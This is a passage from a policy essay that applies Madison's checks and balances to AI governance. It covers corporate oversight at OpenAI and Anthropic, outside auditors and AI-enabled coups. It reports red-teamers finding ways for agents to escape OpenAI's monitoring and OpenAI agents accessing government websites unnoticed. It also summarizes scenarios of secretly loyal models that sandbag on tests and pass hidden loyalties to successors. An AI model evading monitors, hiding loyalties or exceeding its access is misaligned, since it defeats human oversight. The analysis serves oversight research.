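OpenAI later proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After a review of more than a year, Delaware's attorney general decided not to object to a revised plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may pursue a public mission alongside profit. Microsoft received 27 percent of it, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors.

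The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained twenty concessions from OpenAI when it restructured. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, has reviewed them. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays and had met no resistance. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's independence than a clause in a charter, though the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

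The committee's independence is more doubtful. When the group published its review in September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI had agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year, but after ten months it had not named one. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. The two newest directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

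The foundation also has a subtler, financial dependence, because it grows richer as the company it oversees becomes more valuable. Its share of the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more if the company reaches a certain valuation (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion. The directors can't keep the foundation's money for themselves, so it influences them less than a salary would. But a charity that plans to spend billions on good causes still has an honorable reason to want the next model released on time.

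### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, put its check in a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, the trust alone holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The trust can fill four of the seven board seats, while the seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of shareholder votes and can elect the other three directors. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Ordinary shareholders therefore have little say. The trust can also block some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

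Anthropic's trust is more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit on pay, because its trustees don't gain when the share price rises. Its independence on appointments is harder to judge. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can give its opinion but apparently has no vote.

The trustees have weaker tenure than a judge. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written before the share sale, reports that they serve one-year terms. It adds that the trust agreement was not public and presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, investors could abolish the check, and outsiders can't tell how large a majority they would need.

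Vacancies can also weaken the trust's independence. Anthropic announced earlier in 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. By late October one of their four seats was empty, which left them with three of the six remaining directors. Under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties. The trust also had a vacancy, even after a Harvard astrophysicist joined that month. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

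The board also has a check on the trust. A board committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat, or the trust's decision to remove that director if the trust doesn't allege misconduct. If the committee refuses, the company's employees vote on the matter. This vote may protect Anthropic from an erratic trust, but employees may side with their chief executive, as OpenAI's overwhelmingly did in 2023. Anthropic's employees also have a lot of money at stake. The share sale left hundreds of them with more than $100 million each, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026), an essay calling for stricter regulation.

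Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trust win or lose a serious dispute with the company. If the trust ever used the board to replace the chief executive, it would face much the same danger as OpenAI's directors did, because the staff could still leave. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company expects to lose billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market and to need patient investors. The company therefore depends on investors even if the trustees do not.

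### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators avoid some of these problems because they don't work for the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it has relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. In October 2026, it published two reviews that were probably unwelcome to the two companies involved.

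METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

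For the other review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) reports that the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. So an evaluator who can't compel a company to act may still change what it does. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors had no such success, perhaps because the legislature it reported on, unlike a company, had no customers to lose.

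But both reviews needed the companies' permission, which a company can refuse next time. Evaluators who want to return therefore have a reason to soften their reports, though METR's reports show little sign of this. Some important discoveries don't need permission. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that OpenAI's agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without OpenAI noticing.

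The auditors that companies have promised to hire will depend much more on the companies they audit. On 29 September 2026 AI executives signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House that encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which means each company's own board, according to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Görgen, a critic of the accord, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check.

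An invented example shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. An auditor finds a serious flaw and expects to earn 10 from the company over the coming years. If a frank report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the contract, it costs the auditor 5 on average. If the auditor plays the flaw down, there is a 10 percent chance that it comes out later and costs the auditor 30 in lost reputation, or 3 on average, so the auditor does better by playing it down. If a public body assigned the auditor and the company couldn't replace it, a frank report would cost the auditor nothing, while playing the flaw down would still cost 3 on average.

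According to Kornbluh, a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government assign testers to check models before release. A plan prepared for California's governor would have state-licensed auditors oversee the largest laboratories continuously. Either would reduce a company's control over its auditor, though licensing alone would reduce it less if the company still chose among the licensed auditors.

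The federal government already has a testing center inside the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Companies don't choose its staff or pay them, but testing is voluntary, so companies still decide what it can examine. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. The center also answers to a cabinet secretary whom the president can fire at will. Moving it into a new commission would have solved that problem before June 2026, but after *Slaughter* it probably wouldn't. Guaranteed funding, which Kornbluh also wants, would at least make it harder to weaken the center by cutting its budget.

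| | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who grants access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No one outside METR | Mainly donors | The company | No |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | The company | The company | No |
| Federal testing center | The administration | Congress | The company | No |

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them, and American companies can usually fire employees at will. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being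 told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both accounts.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, and a researcher who sends an evaluator more than the rules allow may do real harm. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the breach and decided the punishment in a matter that concerned outside scrutiny of OpenAI. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues can't tell which conversation led to the dismissals. A hearing before dismissal, run by someone outside the company, would help honest employees and make an employer's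 account easier to believe when it is true.

### By what authority?

If a company or its trustees did become fully independent, critics could object that they have no right to check anybody. Madison's departments have the right to resist one another because the public gave each of them its powers. Nobody elected Anthropic's founders or OpenAI's directors, and trustees who choose their own successors look like the "self appointed authority" that Madison considered a precarious protection. Roberts's argument about commissioners applies more strongly to them, because voters who dislike a president's use of power can vote for someone else but cannot remove a chief executive who refuses a government's request. Görgen similarly complains that the accord gave authority over the models to companies that had failed to contain them.

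Private institutions have long checked governments without holding public office. Madison wrote that rival interests are useful throughout "the whole system of human affairs, private as well as public", and he relied on independent churches and interests to protect minorities. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to take the mills. In 1971 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published parts of a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Court refused to let the government stop them. The steel companies and the newspapers had no mandate from voters. They asserted their legal rights for their own reasons, and a public court ruled on their claims.

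This is a good answer for a company that refuses to do something itself. Any ordinary business has the authority to decline a contract or challenge an order in court. The steel companies, for example, asked a court to apply the law to Truman and did not propose to write it themselves. The answer is much weaker when companies make rules for everyone else. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents.

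A newspaper's refusal to print something matters less than a refusal by one of the few companies with a frontier model, because readers have other newspapers. The fewer the suppliers, the more a private refusal resembles a public decision, and the stronger the case for letting a legislature overrule it through an open vote and a law that courts can review. Officials who wanted to compel a company would then have to defend the demand to voters, which would preserve the government's dependence on the people, the control Madison considered primary.

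## Enough strength to resist, and what obedient AI changes

An independent official who is willing to resist also needs enough power to win. In Weingast's model, the two guardians stop the executive whenever both resist, but a real court and legislature could resist together and still lose. Madison addressed this in one sentence of *Federalist 51*, writing that the provision for defense must be "commensurate to the danger of attack".

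### Matching the defense to the danger

Madison thought it impossible to give every department an equal power to defend itself. In a republic the legislature is naturally the strongest, so he wanted to weaken it and strengthen the branches it was likely to encroach on. He would divide it into two chambers with different modes of election and "different principles of action", so that they had as little connection as their shared work allowed. Voters would elect the House every two years, and state legislatures would choose senators for six-year terms, as they did until 1913. A faction that captured one chamber would still need the other. The Constitution strengthened the weak executive mainly through the veto.

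This rule applies to whichever department poses the danger. If the executive becomes the strongest department, Madison's reasoning favors dividing or limiting it and strengthening Congress and the courts. A defense that was once adequate can also become inadequate because the attacker has grown stronger.

The American executive branch has grown enormously. In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, counts nearly three million employees, 400 agencies and more than 40 national emergencies still in force.

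### Does law still bind the president?

Posner and Vermeule (2011) argue in *The Executive Unbound* that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world, because a state that provides welfare and national security has to act through executive agencies, which have gradually come to dominate the other branches. Contemporary Thinkers' *Is the Imperial Presidency Inevitable* explains that Posner and Vermeule see little difference between words that only demand good behavior and words backed by separate powers. If they are right, the separation of powers, which Madison saw as a remedy for parchment barriers, has become one itself.

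Posner and Vermeule borrow part of their argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt held that no law can define an emergency in advance, so real power belongs to whoever decides that one exists and what to do about it. Posner and Vermeule extend this to ordinary times, when they think the law limits the president only somewhat more than it does in an emergency. They think politics still restrains presidents and makes tyranny unlikely.

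Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, replies with evidence from Jack Goldsmith, a lawyer in George W. Bush's administration. More than a hundred officials, including ten or more lawyers, typically review a covert operation before it goes ahead. Military lawyers can veto a target at many points. Inspectors general, whom Congress placed inside the agencies, can see the records and refer crimes to prosecutors. Officials leak to reporters, whose stories prompt lawsuits and hearings. In Goldsmith's cases, action by one overseer prompts others to act, whereas Posner and Vermeule had argued that having many overseers dilutes the responsibility of each. After the Supreme Court let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention in 2008, more than half of the cases ended in orders for relief.

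Another reply, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, begins in September 2008, when the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of their legal authority in a financial crisis. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before the Speaker of the House and pleaded for a new law. He would have had little reason to plead if the executive could do whatever it liked in an emergency.

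Mortenson and Huq are right that law still restrains presidents, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026 supports them. But a milder version of the opposing argument still holds, and Mortenson accepts it. After a scandal, Congress passes a law to restrain the president, but public attention fades and the law has much less effect in the next conflict. This happened with the War Powers Resolution when Bill Clinton bombed Kosovo and when Barack Obama used force in Libya.

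Nearly every restraint on Goldsmith's list works through a person inside the executive who objects, investigates or talks. Mortenson describes the executive as "a loosely affiliated cohort of many, many people" who worry about what the law requires. The best reply to Posner and Vermeule therefore depends on the government having a large human staff.

### What happens when rulers divide their armies

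Some rulers divide their armed forces into rival powers, which the political scientist Erica De Bruin calls counterbalancing. They build a force outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, militarized police or a militia, in the hope that it will stop an army coup.

To find out whether counterbalancing works, De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, which made it hard to tell whether the rival forces had saved them. De Bruin also included cases where counterbalancing failed, and closely studied sixteen coup attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded.

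*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with rival armed forces. The case studies pointed mainly to one cause, that some soldiers have a reason to fight back. A presidential guard that lets a coup succeed can expect the new ruler to disband it, because the old ruler might use it to return. Rival forces could also make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since the commanders of different forces rarely meet.

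Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that new militias and intelligence services account for this increase, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Resentment in the army is a likely cause, but the data can't rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

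Armed rivals also make an attempted coup more likely to become a civil war. In the Dominican Republic, a coup in 1963 was bloodless, but one in 1965 escalated into civil war.

These results support Madison's view of motive, since a guard that resists because it would lose its place behaves much as he expected a senator to. But the results apply only partly to constitutional branches. De Bruin studied military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has, and left out self-coups, in which a sitting ruler seizes more power. Self-coups are the main danger when the executive is the strongest branch, and a presidential guard would probably help carry one out. Counterbalancing protects the ruler from the army, whereas Madison also wanted to protect the public from the ruler.

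Congress and the courts also have no soldiers. This helps keep the branches from fighting when they disagree, since a losing branch can go back to votes and lawsuits. But orders from Congress and the courts take effect only if people with weapons and keys obey them.

### The people every ruler needs

De Bruin became interested in coups during the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. She recalled in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that regimes fell where the military defected, and that where it repressed the protesters, the regimes survived or the conflict became a civil war. The rulers needed soldiers to stay in power, even though the protesters had no legal power to remove them.

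The constitutional checks rely on the same support. A president who loses in court can ignore the judgment only if officials keep carrying out the forbidden policy. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists several reasons American officials have to refuse. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president may prosecute those who obeyed, and many officials have moral or political commitments of their own. People inside the government can also report wrongdoing, which is how the public learned about the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai and the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

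An unlawful order that needs many people's help can fail even if none of them is especially brave. Suppose it needs fifty people, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or calling a reporter. If they decide independently, the chance that all fifty go along quietly is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, a plotter has to worry about the most scrupulous person in the chain, and risks exposure by sounding people out.

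Obedient AI, which reliably does what its controller tells it, could remove this obstacle. If fifty copies of one model did the work, they would probably all give the same answer and so amount to a single veto. Their controller could also try different wordings in private until the model complied. Partial automation would help a plotter too. If AI replaced forty of the fifty people and always obeyed, the chance of quiet cooperation would rise from 8 percent to 60 percent.

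### Three ways obedient AI could enable a coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of this danger. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Small groups could use such systems to seize power in three ways, which can reinforce one another.

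The most visible way to weaken resistance to a leader is to replace people with AI that is openly loyal to that leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country. The head of state is commander-in-chief and insists that they follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both him and the law but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Nobody involved in the purchase has to be planning a coup. The army doesn't have to automate completely either, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

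Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and thinks there will be pressure to make military systems follow the law. But leaders have an interest in obedience and a legitimate claim to some of it. It is also hard to say in advance what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal.

A second danger is hidden loyalty. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with obedient AI. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the company's AI designs military systems that pass the army's tests but serve the executive when ordered. An inspection at the time of purchase might come years too late, because the systems could already be working to pass it. The inspectors may also have weaker AI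 than the company.

A few people could also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI, which would be dangerous even if no army or ministry had adopted it. Rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, or a government may merge their work into one project. Within a company, security rules may keep dangerous abilities from most employees but not from the chief executive. Once AI does the research, fewer people need access. Those who have it could hack other people's robots, or design weapons and build them in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm. They could tell a model secretly loyal to them to perform badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate it.

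These dangers call for different defenses. A legislature that has the motive can see an openly loyal robot army coming and refuse to pay for it. The legislature has much less to react to when loyalty is hidden or access is exclusive, so defending against those dangers depends on inspection and on other people having comparable AI.

Forethought's full scenarios require very capable systems, wide deployment and a failure to notice or respond, so they are far from inevitable. The weaker claim, that a plotter needs fewer willing people as AI takes over more of the work, requires much less. Forethought also makes a good case for imperfect safeguards, which can keep easy opportunities from arising. Many people who would seize such an opportunity may never set out to create one.

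### A president who can supervise everyone

Rozenshtein describes a change that needs no coup and, in his view, no technology much more advanced than what existed in 2025. He argues that AI will expand what presidents can do, through permanent emergencies, automated enforcement, mass persuasion and secret military systems that act too fast for oversight. He also argues that it will give them much tighter control over the executive branch.

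Presidents have always found such control difficult. Before Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, took office, Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. One person can't read every memo or know what millions of employees are doing. Civil servants can delay an order or interpret it narrowly, and sometimes they don't know what the president wants.

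Rozenshtein proposes a thought experiment in which a model learns a president's preferences from speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies then check every memo and recommendation against the model. A president has time for perhaps thirty issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on wetland permits or the labeling of organic food. The White House would check a sample of its answers with the president to keep it accurate.

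The government has taken some early steps in this direction. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, which the Trump administration set up to cut spending, asked federal employees to describe their week's work and used AI to judge whether it was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same tools could assess loyalty or dissent. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch by April 2026, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial. The number shows how fast agencies are adopting AI, but it is weak evidence about presidential control because such an inventory can include many routine tools.

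Some people will not see tighter control as a loss. Voters elect the president and not the civil service, and an official who quietly obstructs a lawful policy defeats their choice. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the same idea in *Slaughter*. That decision made it easier for presidents to fire officials, and they could use AI to decide which ones.

Rozenshtein answers that friction inside the government may help protect the country from tyranny. The argument is convincing for unlawful orders but weaker for lawful ones that officials merely dislike. Staff who are willing to refuse unlawful orders will sometimes obstruct lawful ones too. A well-designed AI system might do better by carrying out lawful policies promptly and refusing illegal ones, but only if someone other than the president can ensure that it was built that way.

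O'Keefe and colleagues add that AI can act before a court has time to intervene, and that it will keep secrets unless someone designs it to report abuses. The loss of leaks would also weaken the political restraint that Posner and Vermeule rely on, because voters can't punish abuses they don't know about.

### An AI that refuses

Anthropic has published an answer to the problem of obedient AI in a document it uses to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It says Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a power grab requires and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an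 essay in the *California Law Review*.

The principle addresses the right danger and could make a large difference. If every copy of a model reliably refused to help with a coup, a plotter could not find a more compliant copy, as he might find a more compliant person in a human workforce. But because the copies are alike, one flaw in the training, or one argument that fools the model, could affect all of them at once.

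The principle also depends heavily on the company. An essay in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. Anthropic writes the text, trains the model on it and can revise both, so the principle is more like an oath that an employer drafts and may rewrite than a constitutional constraint. A government that disliked the principle could also use a more obedient model from another company.

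Forethought proposes writing such rules into government contracts so that neither side could change them alone. It also wants several independent groups to test whether models follow the rules, and auditors with access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code to look for hidden loyalties. Without checks like these, the public has to trust the company's claim that its model would refuse the company's own orders.

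### Strong AI for the weaker branches

Another remedy, besides having a model refuse to help one side, is to give every side its own capable model. Forethought proposes sharing frontier AI with auditors, several government agencies and legislators from all major parties. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the courts may need AI tools most urgently, to keep up with an executive that uses them. This applies Madison's rule to AI by fortifying whichever branch is falling behind.

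Forethought would share different abilities with different people, because some are dangerous in the wrong hands.

| Ability | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First, those who secure critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it |
| AI research | The company's employees and auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public, or at least auditors and all political parties |

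With strong AI, an auditor could search a company's training records for signs of tampering. A congressional committee could use it to read every contract an agency signs instead of a handful, and to draft a precise bill while an abuse was still going on. O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of government AI that automatically reports abuses to Congress or complies with court orders, though they present these as research questions.

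Congress would have trouble forcing such designs on the executive, because a president can veto the bill. It should have an easier time equipping itself, since each chamber runs its own offices.

Better tools won't give a branch a motive to resist, however. When Trump followed the 2025 pocket rescission of foreign aid with another in September 2026, the Government Accountability Office said the new one was illegal. Congress already had the analysis it needed, and the House was in recess. AI would help most where the weaker branch is willing to act but can't keep up. That may be true of a court facing thousands of automated decisions, or an auditor facing a model that no human can fully inspect.

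### One supplier, secret models and a runaway leader

Sharing AI among the branches of government works poorly if they all depend on the same company. A hidden loyalty or security flaw in its model would affect the White House, Congress and the courts at once. A secretly loyal model could also give excellent advice to whoever it serves and slightly worse advice to everyone else, which would be very hard to notice. Buying from several contractors isn't enough if they all use one company's AI to design their products, so Forethought wants military systems to draw on several independent AI developers. Models from different developers could then monitor one another.

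Companies also use new models internally for months before selling them, and they may hold back the most dangerous ones for longer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so they could secure their software, because the model was skilled at hacking. This was a reasonable precaution that gave defenders time to repair their systems, but it also meant that a private company decided who could use a strategically important tool.

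*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would stop a company from keeping its best AI secret, but it would also have let criminals buy Mythos. A narrower rule could require companies to give courts, legislatures and auditors access on the day internal use begins. That would preserve most of the benefit, though each recipient would add to the risk that someone steals or misuses the model.

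The hardest case for the remedy is a company that pulls far ahead. Cotra observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability. Law enforcement and the military might then depend entirely on the leading company's AI (Claude, in Cotra's example), because nothing else could defend against it.

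A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months, and one company is four months ahead of another. The leader is then twice as able. If automated research makes both companies progress ten times as fast and the follower remains four months behind, the leader is ten doublings ahead, or 1,024 times as able by that measure. The follower might catch up by copying the leader's methods, and a shortage of chips might slow the leader down. A thousandfold lead on a benchmark also needn't mean a thousandfold lead in power. But the same problem affects a legislature that receives each model four months late, which would be well equipped at today's pace but nearly helpless if progress were ten times as fast.

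The general gap between the leading companies was still small when Cotra wrote in June 2026, so different branches could have models of similar strength. But a company can move ahead in one dangerous skill much sooner than it does overall. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards, so the public waited about two months. Such a delay is tolerable now but might not be if progress became much faster.

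Even immediate access wouldn't make the parties equal. A company that runs a million copies of a model can do far more with it than a committee that can afford a thousand. Checking often takes less work than doing, since an auditor doesn't have to match the work that went into hiding a loyalty to find it. But a defense commensurate with the danger would still need guaranteed computing power as well as the right to use the model.

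Cotra is wary of trying to keep several companies evenly matched, because a close race leaves each of them less time for safety and the balance would be hard to engineer. Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. A third party would have to verify that companies follow both this rule and the one on internal models. That verifier would need strong AI too, and it would be in a much better position if it started while a rival company's model was still good enough to inspect the leading company's.

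## Federalism and many competing interests

Congress, the courts and the presidency belong to the same national government, so a party that wins enough elections can weaken all the checks among them at once. In the second half of *Federalist 51*, Madison pointed to two features of the United States that would still help. It had state governments as well as a national one, and it was large enough to contain many competing interests.

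### The double security

In a single republic, the people give all their power to one government and rely on its division into departments to prevent abuse. Americans had instead divided their power twice, first between the states and the national government and then among the departments of each. Madison thought this gave their rights a "double security", because the two levels of government would restrain each other while each restrained itself.

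The essay doesn't explain how a state would restrain the national government, and Madison doubted that states would often need to. Bednar's *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government* (2002) collects Madison's reasons. He expected the national government to be busy mainly in wartime. He also asked whether Connecticut's legislators had ever tried to take away the powers of their own townships, and clearly thought they had not.

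Both reasons have weakened over time. The national government now regulates much of daily life in peacetime. Courts once tried to confine it to a limited list of powers. But according to Young (2025), in *States in the Separation of Powers*, since the 1930s they have come to treat federalism much like checks and balances, which gives the states few formal protections.

Bednar also finds a weakness in the design itself. The national branches sometimes have reason to set aside their disputes and compete with the states, since Congress and the president can both gain when authority moves to Washington. Voters can't easily correct this, because a vote for a representative shows little about how the voter wants to divide power between the national and state governments. Bednar therefore relies more on judicial review than Madison did.

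Madison was an unlikely champion of the states. In the 1780s he worried mostly about them encroaching on one another and on Congress. The Virginia Plan, a proposal for the Constitution that historians widely attribute to him, would have let the national legislature veto state laws.

### How states check a president

States have nevertheless become a check on presidents, as Bulman-Pozen (2012) explains in *Federalism as a safeguard of the separation of powers*. Congress often writes a broad law and invites the states to help carry it out. Vague wording usually adds to the president's power, because federal agencies decide what it means. But a state that administers the same law has its own officials, its own reading of the text and authority from Congress to act on it.

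When the state and the federal agency disagree, the state claims to be following Congress's purposes, and the agency has to defend itself in the same terms. Bulman-Pozen points out that states can also call on the courts or Congress as allies. In 2007, for example, Massachusetts and other states persuaded the Supreme Court that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, after George W. Bush's administration had declined to regulate them.

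This check meets several of Madison's conditions. A president can't fire a governor or a state attorney general, and an ambitious state official from the other party can build a career on opposing the president. Party loyalty weakens Congress as a check when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, but it strengthens the check from states that the opposing party runs. Bulman-Pozen considers the arrangement more practical than many proposed reforms because it works with large agencies and polarized parties as they are. However, the states need a federal law to defend, and Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive one on AI.

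### Unjust majorities

States can also oppress people. Madison wrote that a republic must protect society from its rulers and one part of society from another. Elections help against bad rulers but do little against an unjust majority, because that majority wins them.

He had already proposed a remedy in *Federalist 10*, published in November 1787. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest is hostile to other people's rights or to the lasting interests of the community. A government could eliminate factions only by destroying liberty or giving everyone the same opinions, so Madison tried to control their effects. He expected voters to defeat a minority faction, and he wanted a larger republic to prevent a majority faction. A large country contains more kinds of people, so fewer interests command a majority, and those who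 share an unjust aim have more trouble finding one another and acting together.

Suppose that debtors who want to cancel all debts are 60 percent of the voters in one state and 30 percent in each of twelve other equal-sized states. They can pass the law in their own state, but they are only 32 percent of the union. If they were instead 40 percent in the first state and 60 percent in the other twelve, they would be 58 percent of the union and could impose the law on a state that would have rejected it. A larger republic therefore protects well against local majorities, which were Madison's main concern, but poorly against national ones. He predicted that Rhode Island, left to itself, would suffer so much oppression that the factions responsible would soon call for a ruler independent of the people.

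It is also doubtful that voters will defeat a minority faction. According to a critique on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the majority may not know about a policy that harms it, and small groups organize more easily than the general public. This is a serious problem for AI policy, where a few companies have a lot at stake and most voters know little about the details.

### Do the two theories fit together?

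The political scientist Samuel Kernell argued in *The True Principles of Republican Government* (2003) that the checks of *Federalist 51* fit badly with the theory of *Federalist 10*. If competition among many interests already makes national majorities reasonable, the country should let those majorities govern. Separate departments with vetoes obstruct them, and a minority faction that controls one department can block everyone else. Kernell concluded that Madison was more committed to the theory of *Federalist 10* and promoted checks and balances largely to help win ratification.

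Madison's record gives this some support. Bednar recounts that under the Virginia Plan the lower house would have chosen the upper one, and the two houses would have chosen the other branches. Someone determined to give each department a will of its own would have been unlikely to start with that plan. But Bednar also finds that Madison became much more supportive of separate elections after the Convention, so he may have changed his mind.

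Carey's *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model* (1978) answers Robert Dahl and other critics who thought Madison had separated the powers to frustrate majorities. Carey argues that Madison meant to prevent arbitrary government while keeping it under popular control. Law & Liberty's *The Basic Decency of Republican Self-Government* more sharply distinguishes oppression by majorities, which it assigns to *Federalist 10*, from arbitrary rule by the government, which it assigns to *Federalist 47* and the separation of powers. On this view, the theories in the two papers don't conflict, because they address different dangers.

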